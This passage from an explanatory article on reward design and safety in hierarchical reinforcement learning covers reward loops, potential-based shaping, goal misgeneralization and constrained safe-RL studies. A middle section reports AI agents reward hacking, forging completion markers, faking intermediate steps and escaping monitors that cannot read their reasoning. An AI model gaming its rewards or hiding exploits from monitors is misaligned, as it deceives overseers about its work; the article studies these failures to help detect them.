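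Agents have found loops like this in practice. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the theory of extra rewards, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. The agent earned reward for moving towards its goal and received no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a boat-racing agent that earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race.

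### Paying only once

The simplest fix is to reward only the first pickup. Looping then earns 0.1 in total, and finishing is again the better policy. But the reward now depends on whether the agent has held the key before, which may not be clear from its current situation. A reward machine can keep track of this, provided that dropping the key doesn't return the machine to its "no key" state.

The theory by Zhai and colleagues, described above, covers only subgoals that an agent can reach once per episode. For example, it assumes that an agent that picks up a key keeps it for the rest of the episode, which is false if the agent can drop it. In their Pac-Man experiment, agents rewarded for each food pellet had a win rate of 98.4% after 2,500 episodes. The win rate was only 12.9% when agents also earned a point for every step they survived, a reward that breaks the assumption. These agents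 concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and it eventually caught them.

Another fix is to reward intermediate steps only if the whole task succeeds. *OpenReward* (2025) applies this to a language model that judges long answers and can use search tools to check them. It earns its tool-use reward only when its final judgment is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded unconditionally, and too little when only the final judgment was rewarded. The condition wouldn't be enough in DoorKey, where the agent could still pick up the key 300 times before finishing. It would also withhold the key reward until the agent first completed the task, though that reward was meant to help it get that far.

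A one-time reward can still change which behaviour is best, as the detours in the four-door experiment showed. Suppose the door in DoorKey is already open, so the agent can reach the goal in 12 steps without the key or in 18 steps with it. Skipping the key has a return of 0.88. Fetching it has a return of 0.92, with 0.82 from the goal and 0.10 from the key, so the agent gets a higher return by fetching a key it doesn't need.

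### A reward that cancels itself out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general method behind Jewett and Saisubramanian's shaped reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) ,$$

where $s$ is the state before the move and $s'$ the state after it.

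In DoorKey, suppose the potential is 0.1 when the agent holds the key and 0 when it doesn't. Picking up the key gives a shaping reward of $0.99 \times 0.1 - 0 = 0.099$, and dropping it gives $0.99 \times 0 - 0.1 = -0.1$. If the agent drops the key one step after picking it up, the drop is discounted once to −0.099, so the two rewards sum to zero. If the agent holds the key for longer, each step in between gives −0.001, and the discounted total is still zero.

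The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If we write out the discounted sum of these extra rewards, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) .$$

The designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode can end, so the total shaping reward becomes $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies can't change.

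The same subtraction works for single actions. The best achievable return after action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies the Bellman equation

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right] .$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\right] .$$

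This is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra reward, and its solution is $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the extra reward is nearly optimal without it.

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. An agent that reaches the green square with the key must have 0.1 deducted from its reward on its last step. If the designer forgets this deduction for episodes that run out of time, an undiscounted agent earns 0.1 for standing still with the key until the end.

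The returns below use $\gamma = 0.99$ and assume the deduction is in place.

| Reward for the key | Loop until time runs out | Fetch the key and finish (18 steps) | Skip the key when the door is open (12 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 for every pickup | 4.77 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 for the first pickup | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Potential of 0.1 while holding it | 0 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

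Only the potential leaves every return where it was.

### Where the theorem stops

Because the extra rewards always cancel, they give plain REINFORCE only limited help. In a failed episode, the later deductions cancel the 0.099 reward for picking up the key, so the pickup has a return of zero and REINFORCE doesn't make it more likely. The steps the agent takes while holding the key have a return of −0.1, so REINFORCE makes them slightly less likely.

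PPO behaves differently because it relies on value estimates. An untrained value function predicts roughly zero everywhere, so the pickup looks about 0.1 better than expected, and the later deductions have less weight in the estimated advantage. PPO therefore makes the pickup more likely before the agent has ever reached the goal. This benefit fades as the value estimates improve. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, shows that potential-based shaping leaves the true advantage of every action unchanged.

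Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for algorithms that learn Q-values, an agent whose initial Q-values come from the potential makes the same updates throughout training as an agent that receives the extra rewards. The potential is therefore the designer's first guess at how valuable each state is.

Klassen describes a guess of this kind for subgoals. In a grid world from the original paper, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and each step costs one point. If $n$ is the number of subgoals it has completed and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps in the whole route, the potential is

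$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\, t .$$

The 0.5 comes from assuming that the agent is, on average, halfway through its current stage. In a version of DoorKey with the same cost per step, three stages and an 18-step route, the potential would be −15 at the start, −9 once the agent has the key and −3 once the door is open.

The theorem is about which policies are best under the reward, and agents in training don't yet follow those policies. An agent with a misleading potential can spend a long time near the key before its estimates improve, and training may end first. A potential also can't fix flaws in the original reward, as the example of the vase on the shortest route showed.

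A designer who wants the agent to prefer a slower route therefore has to change the ranking of policies, and a mistake in that change can create another loop.

### Good parts, poor whole

A hierarchy can produce unwanted behaviour even if each low-level policy does its own job perfectly. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* presents MAXQ, a method for learning tasks that a programmer has divided into subtasks, and defines two standards of optimality. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. A recursively optimal policy is only locally optimal, in that each subtask's policy is best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

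His example is a robot that starts in a left-hand room and must reach a goal in the right-hand room. Two doors connect the rooms, and the robot loses one point for each move. The programmer defines a subtask, "exit the room", which ends at either door. The rest of the journey is worth −2 from the upper door and −6 from the lower door.

Suppose the robot stands one move from the lower door and three moves from the upper one. Leaving by the lower door gives a total of $-1 - 6 = -7$, and leaving by the upper door gives $-3 - 2 = -5$, so the upper door is better for the whole task. But the exit subtask ends at the door, so its policy compares only −1 with −3 and takes the lower door. This behaviour is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. The agents described earlier that went to the nearest coffee machine, or ran at full speed past the point where they had to turn, made the same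 kind of mistake.

The programmer can fix this by giving the exit subtask a final reward of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one. The totals are then −5 for the upper door and −7 for the lower one, so the agent chooses correctly. But these final rewards are the values of the rest of the task, which the agent is supposed to learn. Dietterich mentions an algorithm that starts with guesses and improves them, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly and isn't always faster than learning without a hierarchy. In practice he gave a reward of 0 for ending a subtask in a desirable state and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for ending it anywhere else.

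One advantage of recursive optimality is that a policy for leaving a room ignores what comes next, so it can be reused in another task. A person watching the robot can also predict its behaviour more easily, because they can expect it to take the nearest door without knowing what it will do afterwards.

A badly defined subgoal can stop the robot from finishing. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer defines the right-hand room's subtask to succeed when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, which looks natural because it resembles the definition for the left-hand room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left-hand room. That room's subtask sends it out again, and the cycle repeats forever. Unlike the key-dropping agent, this robot loses a point on every move of the main task. The loop comes entirely from the rule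 for when a subtask has succeeded, and counting only the goal as success removes it. Dietterich warns, however, that such mistakes can be hard to avoid in complex tasks.

A hierarchy can also prevent some loops. In MAXQ, the programmer decides which actions each subtask may use. In Dietterich's taxi task, the navigation subtask allows only moves, so the taxi can't put down its passenger on the way. If no subtask in a DoorKey hierarchy allowed the drop action, the agent couldn't repeatedly pick up the key, whatever the reward.

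### When an agent wants keys for their own sake

The unwanted behaviour described so far came from the reward or from the definition of a subtask, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent still acts competently but appears to pursue a goal other than the one it was trained on.

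The most relevant experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses a maze containing keys and chests. When the agent walks into a key, the key is added to its inventory. When it walks into a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. They trained the agent with PPO, from images of the maze, on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests.

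In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it detected the keys displayed in its inventory, in a corner of the image, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Keys were scarce during training, so every key led to a chest, and an agent that pursued keys earned as much reward as one that pursued chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it came across them more often than rewards.

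The evidence is thinner than for the paper's other experiments. The paper describes the behaviour and plots the average return, which was much lower on the test levels, but it doesn't report how often the agent collected unnecessary keys.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task as a grid world and measured how much variety in training it takes to prevent the problem. Most of their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests. A small share of the training levels and all the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents misgeneralized unless at least about 10% of the training levels had more keys than chests.

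Their theory explains why a small share isn't enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of levels distinguish an agent that pursues keys from one that pursues chests. An agent that fails completely on those levels and is perfect on the others loses only 0.01 on average. If training stops when the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible return, the agent can end up with the wrong goal.

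Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training instead on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its return is far below the best possible one. They prove that an agent with low worst-case regret across a set of levels can't misgeneralize badly on any of them. In most of their experiments, choosing levels by estimated regret helped. But in the keys and chests environment, the most flexible of these methods did worse than training on random levels when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past results. If the agent has rarely opened many chests on a level, those results give a poor estimate of how many it could open. When the researchers computed the best possible return exactly and used that instead, the same method worked at every nonzero share of many-key levels they tried, down to one in 100,000.

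Neither study used subgoal rewards, so these results aren't evidence against them. The agents had flat policies and a correct reward, but they still learned to value the intermediate step. The experiments show that leaving subgoals out of the reward doesn't stop an agent from adopting them as goals. If the designer had rewarded every key, the agents would have earned reward for collecting useless ones, and the fault would have been in the reward.

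Explicit subgoals might make the problem better or worse. A reward machine or a planner could move the agent on to "open a chest" after its first key, so a low-level policy that tends to pursue keys would have less time to do so. But if the high level learns which subgoal to choose, it could learn to choose "get a key" too often, for the same reason as the flat agent. Standard DoorKey can't show which happens, because the agent always needs exactly one key. An experimenter could add a second key or leave the door open, then count how often each type of agent makes a detour to get a key it doesn't need.

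### Can visible subgoals expose an exploit?

But breaking a task into named subgoals might also expose reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how it is defined or measured. A person who reads a log of a hierarchical agent's choices and finds "get the key" 300 times in a row will know that something is wrong.

In *The Horcrux*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) describe a system in which a planner generates goals, a coordinator assigns them, and executors carry them out. Each module is a small GPT-2-style language model. The paper reports that dividing a task into 12 to 25 steps reduced the frequency of reward hacking by 34% across four types of failure, and that hacking was most common at 4 to 8 steps.

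The experiment is weak evidence. The system was trained on 1,000 text samples from a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, and no agent acted in an environment, although the paper's subtitle refers to embodied AI. The test set had 50 samples, with between 0 and 25 in each category of hacking. Even in a category with 25 samples, a fall from 9 cases to 6 would be a reduction of a third. Sahoo and Junkin set the thresholds for detecting hacking by hand, so a change in the count may partly reflect their choice of thresholds.

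Sahoo and Junkin's explanation is also uncertain. They suggest that shallow plans constrain behaviour too little and very detailed plans add noise. If so, hacking should be most common at the two extremes, but they describe a peak at moderate depths. They acknowledge that the link between depth and hacking is only a correlation, and that a limit on the model's capacity could have produced the pattern. The abstract claims an advantage over monitors that watch behaviour, but the main results don't include a direct comparison with one.

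Larger studies from 2026 give better evidence about what a record of an agent's steps reveals, although they don't test designer-supplied subgoals. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gave 17 models 38 tasks each and found 105 cases of spontaneous reward hacking, about one run in six. In 57 of these cases, the researchers looked for the first step that showed a tendency to exploit the evaluation. That step often came while the agent was exploring the task and how it was scored. A monitor that checks each step might therefore notice the exploit before it becomes hard to spot in an ordinary-looking solution.

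How many exploits a monitor catches depends on what it can read. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 as a monitor to score agents' records for suspicious behaviour, with 2,352 legitimate runs for comparison. The table shows how many exploits it caught at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate runs.

| What the monitor could read | Exploits caught |
|---|---|
| Actions and the agent's full reasoning | 82% |
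| Actions and reasoning without explicit mentions of hacking | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 44% |

A list of subgoals would give a monitor more information than the actions alone, but probably less than the agent's full reasoning, and it would help only if the subgoals reflected what the agent was doing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that monitors missed hacking when the model's written reasoning didn't mention the behaviour that the flawed reward favoured. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised two measures of detection by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The label "get the key" could be just as uninformative if the low-level policy had learned to do something else when given that subgoal.

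Agents can also fake subgoals. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) has a category for agents that forge completion markers, invent intermediate files or skip required checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it and then guess the answer. The survey lists rewarding individual steps as a remedy for hacking, since rewarding only the final state leaves the steps unconstrained. But rewarding each step also gives the agent a reason to produce steps that only look complete.

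One safeguard is to compare every claim of progress with evidence from outside the agent. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tests monitors on a task in which an agent has to reconcile a list of orders. The agent can cheat by removing orders from the list or by marking an order complete before doing the work. One version of the monitor receives only the final report, another also receives a complete log of actions, and a third also receives a record of what evidence existed when the agent marked each order complete. In DoorKey, a monitor could check the simulator's state to see whether the agent holds the key. That would catch a false claim to have the key, but the monitor would also have to count pickups to catch the agent that keeps dropping it.

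## Do hierarchical agents take fewer unsafe actions?

Subgoals alone don't reliably reduce unsafe actions. When researchers kept the hierarchy but removed the explicit safety mechanism, the agents generally broke the rules more often. But an agent that must respect a safety limit often stops pursuing its goal, and subgoals do seem to help it reach the goal within the limit.

Testing either effect requires a count of unsafe actions. Yu, Gao and colleagues don't report one for their DoorKey agents in their abstract. The studies below include such counts, mostly for simulated robots.

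### Maximise reward, but keep the cost below a limit

Designers usually count unsafe actions with a second signal, called the cost. In the DoorKey test with three forbidden squares, the agent would incur a cost of 1 each time it entered one. A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d ,$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $J_c$ is the expected total cost of an episode, and $d$ is a limit that the designer sets.

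The limit applies to the average across episodes. With $d = 0.1$, the agent may enter a forbidden square once in every ten episodes, or ten times in one episode out of a hundred. Only $d = 0$ rules out entering forbidden squares.

A common way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr) .$$

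Training raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. This can teach the agent not to break the vase on the shortest route. Walking around the vase earns 0.0028 less, so if breaking it has a cost of 1, any $\lambda$ above 0.0028 (ignoring the discount) makes the longer route the better policy.

Unsafe actions during training should be counted separately from unsafe actions by the finished policy. Crashes during training matter if a robot learns in a real kitchen, but they do no harm if it learns in a simulator.

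### Two safe subgoals with a hazard between them

A hierarchical agent can still take unsafe actions when its high level chooses only safe subgoals. Suppose the key and the door in DoorKey are on safe squares, with a forbidden square directly between them. "Get the key" and "open the door" are both safe subgoals, but a low-level policy that gets more reward for reaching the door quickly will cross the forbidden square.

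Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan (2022), in *HiSaRL*, summarise the problem as "Safe Plan ≠ Safe Framework". They illustrate it with an agent that leaves the planned path between two subgoals and hits an obstacle. Their remedy is a Lyapunov function $V(x)$, which gives every robot position $x$ a number. It is zero at the subgoal and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step:

$$V(x_{t+1}) < V(x_t) .$$

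The positions where $V$ is below some constant form a region around the subgoal. A robot that starts inside this region can't leave it, because $V$ would have to rise. If the region contains no obstacles, the whole trip to the subgoal is safe. However, Xiong and colleagues train a neural network to represent $V$, so the argument holds only where the network is accurate.

The study reports far fewer safety violations with this protection than with a plain hierarchy, based on 1,000 simulations with tasks that included flight, a sweeping robot and cars changing lanes. Both versions were hierarchical, so the improvement came from the protection.

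The protection works only if the robot can follow the plan. *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues, 2024) tested Lyapunov-RRT, which combines a route planner with regions of this kind, on a simulated car in narrow corridors. The planner did not account for how a car turns, and the regions had to be very small to fit the corridors. On the harder set of tasks, the car reached its goal in 16% of runs and collided in 78%.

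### How ITES checks the subgoal and the way there

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes ITES, a method that adds a safety term to each level. The high level picks a position for the robot to reach every 10 or 20 steps, depending on the task. The low level earns more reward the closer the robot gets to that position. The high level learns which positions to pick, so the subgoals don't come from prior knowledge.

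ITES trains a cost model, a network that estimates the probability that a position is safe. In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot called an ant has to navigate a maze, with a cost of 1 for every step it spends too close to a wall. The ant observes its own coordinates and joints but not the walls, so the cost model has to learn where the unsafe zone is from places the ant has visited. After 30,000 random steps, the cost model recognised only 20–30% of the unsafe positions, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become reliable. The method therefore depends on the ant entering the unsafe zone during training.

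The high level learns by minimising the loss

$$L^h = -Q^h + \beta_{\text{adj}} L_{\text{adj}} - \beta_{\text{safe}}\, C_M(s_g, s) + \lambda\, Q^h_c .$$

$Q^h$ is the reward the agent can expect if it chooses subgoal $s_g$ in state $s$. $L_{\text{adj}}$ penalises subgoals that are too far to reach before the agent chooses again. $C_M$ is the cost model's estimate that the subgoal is safe, and $Q^h_c$ is the expected cost from now until the end of the episode. The two $\beta$s are fixed weights, while $\lambda$ rises and falls as in the Lagrangian method.

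Gorbov and colleagues found that the cost model alone was not enough. Without $Q^h_c$, the high level could learn to choose safe positions that the low level couldn't feasibly reach, such as a point behind an obstacle. Suppose one subgoal is behind a wall, with a 99% chance of being safe and an expected cost of 40, and another is in the open, with a 95% chance of being safe and an expected cost of 10. The cost model slightly favours the point behind the wall because it scores only the destination, while $Q^h_c$ strongly favours the point in the open because it also counts the expected cost of getting there.

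ITES uses simulated journeys to teach its low-level policy to avoid unsafe positions. It trains a world model, a set of networks that predict the robot's next state from its current state and action. During training, it runs the low-level policy in this model for a random number of steps, then uses the cost model to estimate whether the robot would be in a safe position. The policy's loss is smaller if the estimated position is safe. Because the number of steps is random, the checks cover the whole journey on average. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the cost of every simulated step, but this made training less stable and the agent less safe.

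The paper describes this as verifying actions before the robot takes them. But in the published algorithm, the imagined steps affect only training, and nothing blocks an unsafe action when the robot is running.

### A robot that stands still is safe

Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with flat agents that also had a cost limit. The tasks were a C-shaped maze, a W-shaped maze, and a robot arm that had to push an object to a target without moving it through a hazardous area. Each cell gives the success rate and then the average cost per episode, over five training runs.

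| Agent | C-shaped maze (limit 25) | W-shaped maze (limit 200) | Pushing (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88%, 15.2 | 35%, 183 | 42%, 12.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 0%, 13 | 0%, 216.3 | 0%, 6.7 |
| CUP | 0%, 6.8 | 0%, 103.5 | 1%, 46.1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 20%, 41.2 | 0%, 105 | 0%, 51.3 |

In the C-shaped maze, CUP had less than half the safety cost of ITES but never reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that several flat agents kept their cost low by standing still, so an agent that never moved would rank first if agents were compared only on unsafe actions. ITES did not take the fewest unsafe actions in any of the three tasks, but it succeeded far more often and its average cost stayed below the limit.

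The paper also claims that ITES met the limit consistently across training runs, but this is doubtful for the C-shaped maze, where the reported cost is 15.2 ± 17.3. Costs in this task can't be negative, and five numbers between 0 and 25 with a mean of 15.2 have a standard deviation of at most about 14. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, some of the runs or episodes must have exceeded the limit.

The flat agents failed in the mazes largely because their reward depended on the straight-line distance to the goal. To get around a wall, the ant has to accept lower rewards for a while, and the flat agents didn't learn to do this. Some of them did much better in a simpler navigation task with a sparse reward and a cost limit of 40, although CUP and SafeDreamer still earned very little. FOCOPS, a flat agent, earned almost 90% of the reward that ITES did (7.6 against 8.6), with about two thirds of the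 cost (22.9 against 33.5).

In the C-shaped maze, ITES succeeded about as often as two other hierarchical agents, one without safety terms and one with only a Lagrange multiplier. Gorbov and colleagues report a 42% reduction in cost violations, which they credit to the cost model and the world model. Removing the low level's safety term made the cost vary more, because the robot could break the rules on its way to a safe subgoal.

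In tests, a flat agent that learned from imagined steps was considerably less safe than ITES. But it considered only the next 10 steps, while the high level of ITES also estimated safety up to the end of the episode. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the hierarchy rather than the longer-term estimate.

A designer would also have to tune the method's safety weights. The high level's weight was 800 in the maze and pushing tasks but 10 in the simpler navigation tasks, and the low level's was 6 in one group and 0.001 in the other.

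### Subgoals and safety terms do different jobs

The earlier study by Angulo and colleagues, whose method is called SPEIS, most clearly separates the effect of subgoals from the effect of a cost limit. It compared agents with both, with only subgoals, with only a cost limit, and with neither.

SPEIS uses subgoals only during training. A second policy proposes a state between the robot's current state and its distant goal, and the main policy learns to act towards the goal much as it would towards that intermediate state. After training, the robot runs only the main policy, so it has no subgoals that people could change to redirect it.

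Each cell gives the success rate and then the collision rate in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks.

| Subgoals | Cost limit | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 61.3%, 12.3% | 30.1%, 77.6% | 8%, 15% |
| No | Yes | 53.6%, 3.5% | 56.2%, 4.1% | 2%, 10% |
| Yes | No | 88.6%, 11.1% | 75.8%, 23.9% | 74.1%, 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 92.5%, 2.5% | 74.8%, 5.1% | 79.2%, 5.8% |

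Without a cost limit, subgoals greatly increased success but had no consistent effect on collisions. The point robot collided about as often with subgoals as without them, and the four-legged robot collided more. The car's collision rate appears to fall sharply, but its success and collision rates with neither subgoals nor a limit can't both be right. A run with a collision can't count as a success, yet the two rates add up to more than 100%.

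In the study by Angulo and colleagues, the cost limit made the robots safer, and subgoals let them reach the goal despite the limit. Adding the limit to agents with subgoals reduced collisions by more than 70% for all three robots. Adding subgoals to agents that already had the limit changed collisions much less, and sometimes increased them, but it greatly increased success. The researchers observed that the agent with a limit and no subgoals tended to stay where it was.

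The separation isn't perfect. Every agent lost 100 points for a collision, so even those without a cost limit had a reason to avoid crashing. In SPEIS, the subgoal term also replaced the bonus for random exploration that agents without subgoals received.

### Predicting collisions at an intersection

A hierarchy gives designers a convenient place to put a safety check, because the high level chooses from a short list. *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections* (Huang, 2025) uses such a check in simulated traffic. Once per second, the high level picks one of 12 points along the car's possible routes. For each point, a neural network predicts how the car and the five nearest vehicles would move over the next second. If the predicted paths collide, the system subtracts $10^8$ from that point's score, so the chance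 of choosing it is effectively zero.

Huang tested each agent on 50 patterns of traffic at each of three intersections, or 150 runs in total.

| Agent | Success rate | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy with collision prediction | 94.7% | 3.3% |
| Hierarchy without collision prediction | 81.3% | 11.3% |
| Flat SAC | 74.0% | 10.0% |
| Flat PPO | 47.3% | 31.3% |

Without its collision predictor, Huang's hierarchical agent collided in about 17 runs, compared with 15 for a flat agent using SAC, a standard algorithm. With the predictor, the hierarchical agent collided in only 5, but Huang did not give a flat agent a predictor. The hierarchical agent used PPO, another standard algorithm, at both levels, and even without the predictor it had far fewer collisions than a flat PPO agent. The hierarchy may be responsible, but the flat PPO agent also hadn't learned to drive well, and the hierarchical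 agent earned extra rewards for reaching subgoals. Either or both could explain much of the difference.

In theory, the check has no effect when the network predicts a collision for all 12 points, because the system subtracts the same number from every score and the probabilities stay the same. The check also affects only the choice of subgoal. The low level decides how to reach the subgoal, and only a collision penalty discourages it from crashing.

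Huang ran the first 800 of the 2,000 training episodes without the safety check because the predictor needed time to learn. The training curves show only success rates, so we can't tell how many collisions happened before or after Huang switched the check on.

### One safety budget for two levels

If an episode has a single cost limit, a hierarchical agent needs a way to divide it among the subgoals. Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, considered letting the upper level set a separate budget for each subgoal. They rejected this because there are infinitely many combinations of subgoal and budget, and a strict budget can teach the lower level not to reach its subgoal.

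In their method, HiLiTE, only the upper level enforces the limit. The lower level earns a reward for reaching its subgoal and loses some for every unit of cost, so it learns to get there cheaply. The upper level estimates the cost of the whole episode from three quantities:

$$\overleftarrow{V}(s) + V(s) - V^{l}(s) \le C .$$

Here $\overleftarrow{V}(s)$ is the expected cost from the start of the episode through the current stage, $V(s)$ is the expected cost from the current stage to the end, and $V^l(s)$ is the cost of the current stage, which the first two terms both include. $C$ is the limit.

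Suppose the limit is 60 and the agent has an expected cost of 20 so far. One subgoal would add 10 on the way there and 40 afterwards. The estimate is $30 + 50 - 10 = 70$, which is over the limit. A detour that adds nothing on the way and 30 afterwards gives $20 + 30 - 0 = 50$, so the upper level may choose it. These costs are averages over many episodes, so an agent that has already reached a cost of 50 in the current episode may still use the average of 20.

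Pankayaraj and Varakantham tested HiLiTE in grid worlds with hand-placed subgoals, which makes this the closest of these studies to DoorKey. In one grid, the agent earned 5,000 points for reaching the goal with a key and 1,000 for reaching it without one, and each step into a pit counted 10 toward a safety limit. HiLiTE stayed within limits of 60 and 90 and earned almost as much as a hierarchical agent with no limit. Two flat methods also stayed within these limits but earned much less. HiLiTE behaved similarly with three subgoals and with seven.

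In a second grid, with four rooms and a limit of 30, only HiLiTE met the limit. The unconstrained hierarchical agent exceeded it, so a hierarchy alone was not enough. The two flat methods also exceeded it, although they had explicit constraints. This is some of the better evidence that a hierarchy can help an agent obey a limit, but the hierarchy isn't the only difference between HiLiTE and the flat methods. One of them enforces the limit in much the same way as HiLiTE but lacks the penalty for cost that HiLiTE applies at its lower level.

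### Skills learned from successes can be unsafe

Some hierarchical agents learn their low-level skills from recordings of successful behaviour. Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) argue in *SAFER* that these skills can promote unsafe behaviour. A model trained only on successes hasn't learned which actions to avoid, so in a new situation it may assign a fairly high probability to an unsafe one. In their example, a household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot.

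They tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to lift an object out of a box without touching the box. The table gives the average number of violations during 50,000 steps of training on each of six tasks.

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat SAC, no skills | 2,045 | 876 | 1,055 | 2,736 | 2,188 | 756 |
| PARROT, skills from successes | 6,332 | 307 | 13 | 541 | 2,414 | 932 |
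| PARROT with a context variable | 5,929 | 1,576 | 1,039 | 5,056 | 2,796 | 2,085 |
| SAFER | 610 | 51 | 10 | 455 | 1,707 | 7 |

PARROT's skills tripled the number of violations on the first task, where the agent never succeeded. They also led to more violations on tasks 5 and 6, but those differences are within the variation between runs. On the other three tasks, they greatly reduced violations. Skills from successful recordings can therefore make an agent either safer or less safe, and the designer may not know which until the agent starts training.

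SAFER also learns from recordings of unsafe actions. Its training objective raises the probability of safe actions and lowers that of unsafe ones:

$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c) .$$

The variable $c$ summarises recent camera images, including where the box is. The agent in the third row of the table also had a context variable but learned only from successes. It had more violations than SAFER on every task, so the context variable alone doesn't explain SAFER's advantage. SAFER also restricts the high level to choices that led to unsafe actions at most 15% of the time in the recorded data, which probably contributed. The method requires someone to record and label failures first.

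Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning*, add a risk predictor to the skills, which are short sequences of actions. They label a recorded skill as unsafe if an accident happened during it. They leave all other skills unlabelled rather than calling them safe, because recordings contain few accidents and a skill that caused none in the recording might still be risky.

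Before the robot acts, the method samples a group of skills from the current policy and keeps those with the lowest predicted risk. It then samples new skills similar to these and repeats the process several times. The search selects skills only by risk, so reward affects the choice only through the policy that proposes the first group.

They trained four simulated robots for a million steps each, ending an episode whenever a robot fell over or hit its head. They scored each method by its average reward per step divided by its total number of violations. Their method scored highest with three of the robots, though with the humanoid it was nearly tied with another method (0.72 against 0.71). This score can hide unsafe behaviour, because an agent that doubles both its reward and its violations keeps the same score.

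For two of the robots, Zhang and Guo removed the risk predictor but kept the skills. The agents did much worse, which again suggests that the skills weren't enough on their own. Zhang and Guo didn't test a flat agent with a comparable risk predictor.

### When "controllability" means predictable rewards

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, use the word "controllability" for something much narrower than people's ability to determine what an agent does. They start from Option-Critic, the method that learns its own options, and define the controllability of option $o$ in state $s$ as

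$$C(s, o) = -\,\mathbb{E}_a\left[\delta^2(s, o, a)\right] .$$

The error $\delta$ is the difference between the return the agent predicted and the improved estimate it has after taking an action. Controllability is highest, at zero, when the agent's predictions are always right. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(s_0, o_0) + \psi\, C(s_0, o_0)\right] ,$$

where $s_0$ and $o_0$ are the state and option at the start of an episode and $\psi$ is a weight. Setting $\psi$ to zero gives ordinary Option-Critic, so experimenters can test the safety term without changing the hierarchy.

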